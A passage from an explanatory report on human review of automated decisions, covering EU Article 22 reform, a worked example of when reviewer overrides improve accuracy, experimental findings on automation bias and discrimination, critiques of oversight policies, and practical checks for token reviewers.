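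That is a smaller change than the Commission wanted, but it could still let a lender claim the contract exception and leave refusals to software, even when its staff could easily assess the applications. The borrower would keep the right to human intervention after a refusal, so EU law would move some way towards the British model. The text was still under negotiation in August 2026, and Article 22 continues to apply as it stands.

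### Whether a reviewer improves the result

All four laws assume that a person can improve on the machine's output. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. A reviewer then overrides 100 of the 1,000, correcting 30 errors but reversing 70 decisions that were right, which leaves 910 correct.

**Right after review = 950 + 30 − 70 = 910**

In a yes-or-no case, a reviewer who overrides the AI either corrects an error or creates one. Review therefore increases the number of right answers only if more than half the overrides correct errors. The table compares this reviewer with others.

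| Reviewer | Overrides | Overrides that hit errors | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 5 | 860 |
| The reviewer above | 100 | 30 | 910 |
| Overrides only with strong outside evidence | 20 | 15 | 960 |
| Never makes a mistake | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |

The reviewer in the example catches 60% of the machine's errors and finds errors six times as often as someone overriding at random. They still do harm because correct answers far outnumber errors, so wrongly overriding even a small share of the correct answers outweighs the corrections.

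The same reviewer would improve the results of a less accurate machine. If the machine got only 800 cases right and the reviewer's success rates stayed the same, review would raise the total to about 861. If it got 990 right, review would lower the total to about 923. Review helps only when the machine is right less than about 89% of the time, so if a legislature requires review of an early system, the rule may do harm once the system improves.

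The review that left 910 cases right corrected 30 errors and introduced 70 new ones. It could still be worthwhile if the corrected errors were wrongly stopped benefits and the new ones were small overpayments, as long as a wrongly stopped benefit did more than 2.3 times as much harm as an overpayment.

### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation and came mainly from decision-making tasks. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better, which is consistent with the example above. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at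 many more tasks.

Unlike most of those experiments, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined real decisions by officials, in this case bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. It used statistical methods to deal with the selective labels problem. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking events.

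Unlike the other bail study, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, favours leaving the decision to the judge. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues randomly varied whether a judge deciding on cash bail received a risk assessment. The assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The two studies covered different tools, judges and courts, so an authority should test its own reviewers instead of relying on either result.

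Reviewers may also fail to stop discrimination, which is the task lawmakers most want them to perform. The European Commission's own research centre tested this with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, found that participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Some said in interviews that they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, found a similar pattern among 528 people who screened job applicants. They chose each racial group equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one, but when the AI favoured one group, they followed it up to 90% of the time.

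Training does not reliably solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI. Half the doctors saw correct suggestions from a language model, and the others saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Real systems err less often than that, which probably makes their errors harder to notice, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to suspect the next one.

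This means that a law cannot count on a person to catch a machine's errors merely because the person is there. Doctors can still have good reason to consult AI, as the title of a 2026 study indicates: *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green reaches a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Worse, he says, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in charge. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or supplier. The Wisconsin ruling in *Loomis* illustrates his concern, since the court accepted a secret risk score partly because a judge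 would make the final decision.

Green would make the agency show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public and its representatives would then have a say before the agency could adopt the tool.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree that adding a person often fails, but in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) they blame laws that regulate the person and the machine separately. They argue that the law should regulate the whole system, including how the two work together. Lawmakers would start by stating what the person is for. Besides correcting errors, a person may give reasons, treat someone with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. Each role needs different skills and working conditions, and somebody who is good at one may be poor at another.

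This change affects what powers and resources reviewers need. A benefits agency that employs reviewers to hear claimants' explanations need not let them override the software on a hunch. It could let them change a result only when the claimant supplies a fact the software did not have, which would make them more like the reviewer in the table who makes 20 overrides and gets 15 right. If the agency wanted them to find errors in the software itself, it would have to give them test results and enough time to investigate.

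Green's objection still applies if the system is bad enough. No arrangement of reviewers would have made Robodebt lawful, because its method conflicted with the statute. A legislature can draw on both arguments by first requiring proof that the tool is fit for use, and then defining the reviewer's role. It can also borrow from the four laws: Article 14's duty to design for oversight, the ICO's insistence on review before the decision takes effect, Britain's right to contest, and California's burden of proof.

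### Checking that the reviewer is real

An inspector who visits an organisation can examine four things.

| Check | What to ask for | Sign of a token reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How many outputs reviewers change, and how many of those changes prove right | Far fewer changes than the machine's known errors |
| Time per case | The time spent on each file, separately for approvals and refusals | Refusals take seconds and approvals take minutes |
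| Facts the machine lacks | What reviewers can see or ask that the software did not use | They see only the score, or the data that produced it |
| Authority | Who can change a result, and what happened to staff who did | Disagreement needs a manager's approval or counts against a target |

A low override rate can be a good sign if the machine is very accurate, so the inspector has to compare it with the machine's error rate. If tests show 50 errors in every 1,000 cases and reviewers change two of those results, they are catching at most two of the 50 errors. A high override rate is also weak evidence that review works, because the reviewer in the example overrode 10% of cases and made the results worse.

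The time available for review is easy to check before a system starts. If an agency expects 400 cases a day and a proper review takes eight minutes, it needs about 53 hours of work a day, or eight reviewers working seven hours each. An agency that has budgeted for two reviewers has allowed about two minutes per case and should not describe the review as meaningful.

An employer's targets may prevent reviewers from using their formal authority to override a system. The 1% target at naviHealth, for example, left staff almost no room to deviate from the software's estimates. In 2019 the ICO warned that reviewers need to be confident they will not be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO added that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed the cases,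 the organisation's decisions may count as solely automated.

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to give them cases with known errors. Airports do this with screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A benefits agency could add 100 wrongly refused claims from invented claimants to the queue over several months. If reviewers caught only 12, they would be little protection for real claimants. The agency would also need an independent expert to recheck a random sample of real cases in which reviewers overrode the machine, without knowing what either had decided, to find out how often reviewers overturn correct decisions.

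If reviewers fail these tests, the agency can give them more time, better information or a narrower task, and test them again. If they still fail, the agency should stop counting them as a safeguard. Whoever authorised the system would then have to decide whether it is good enough to work without them.
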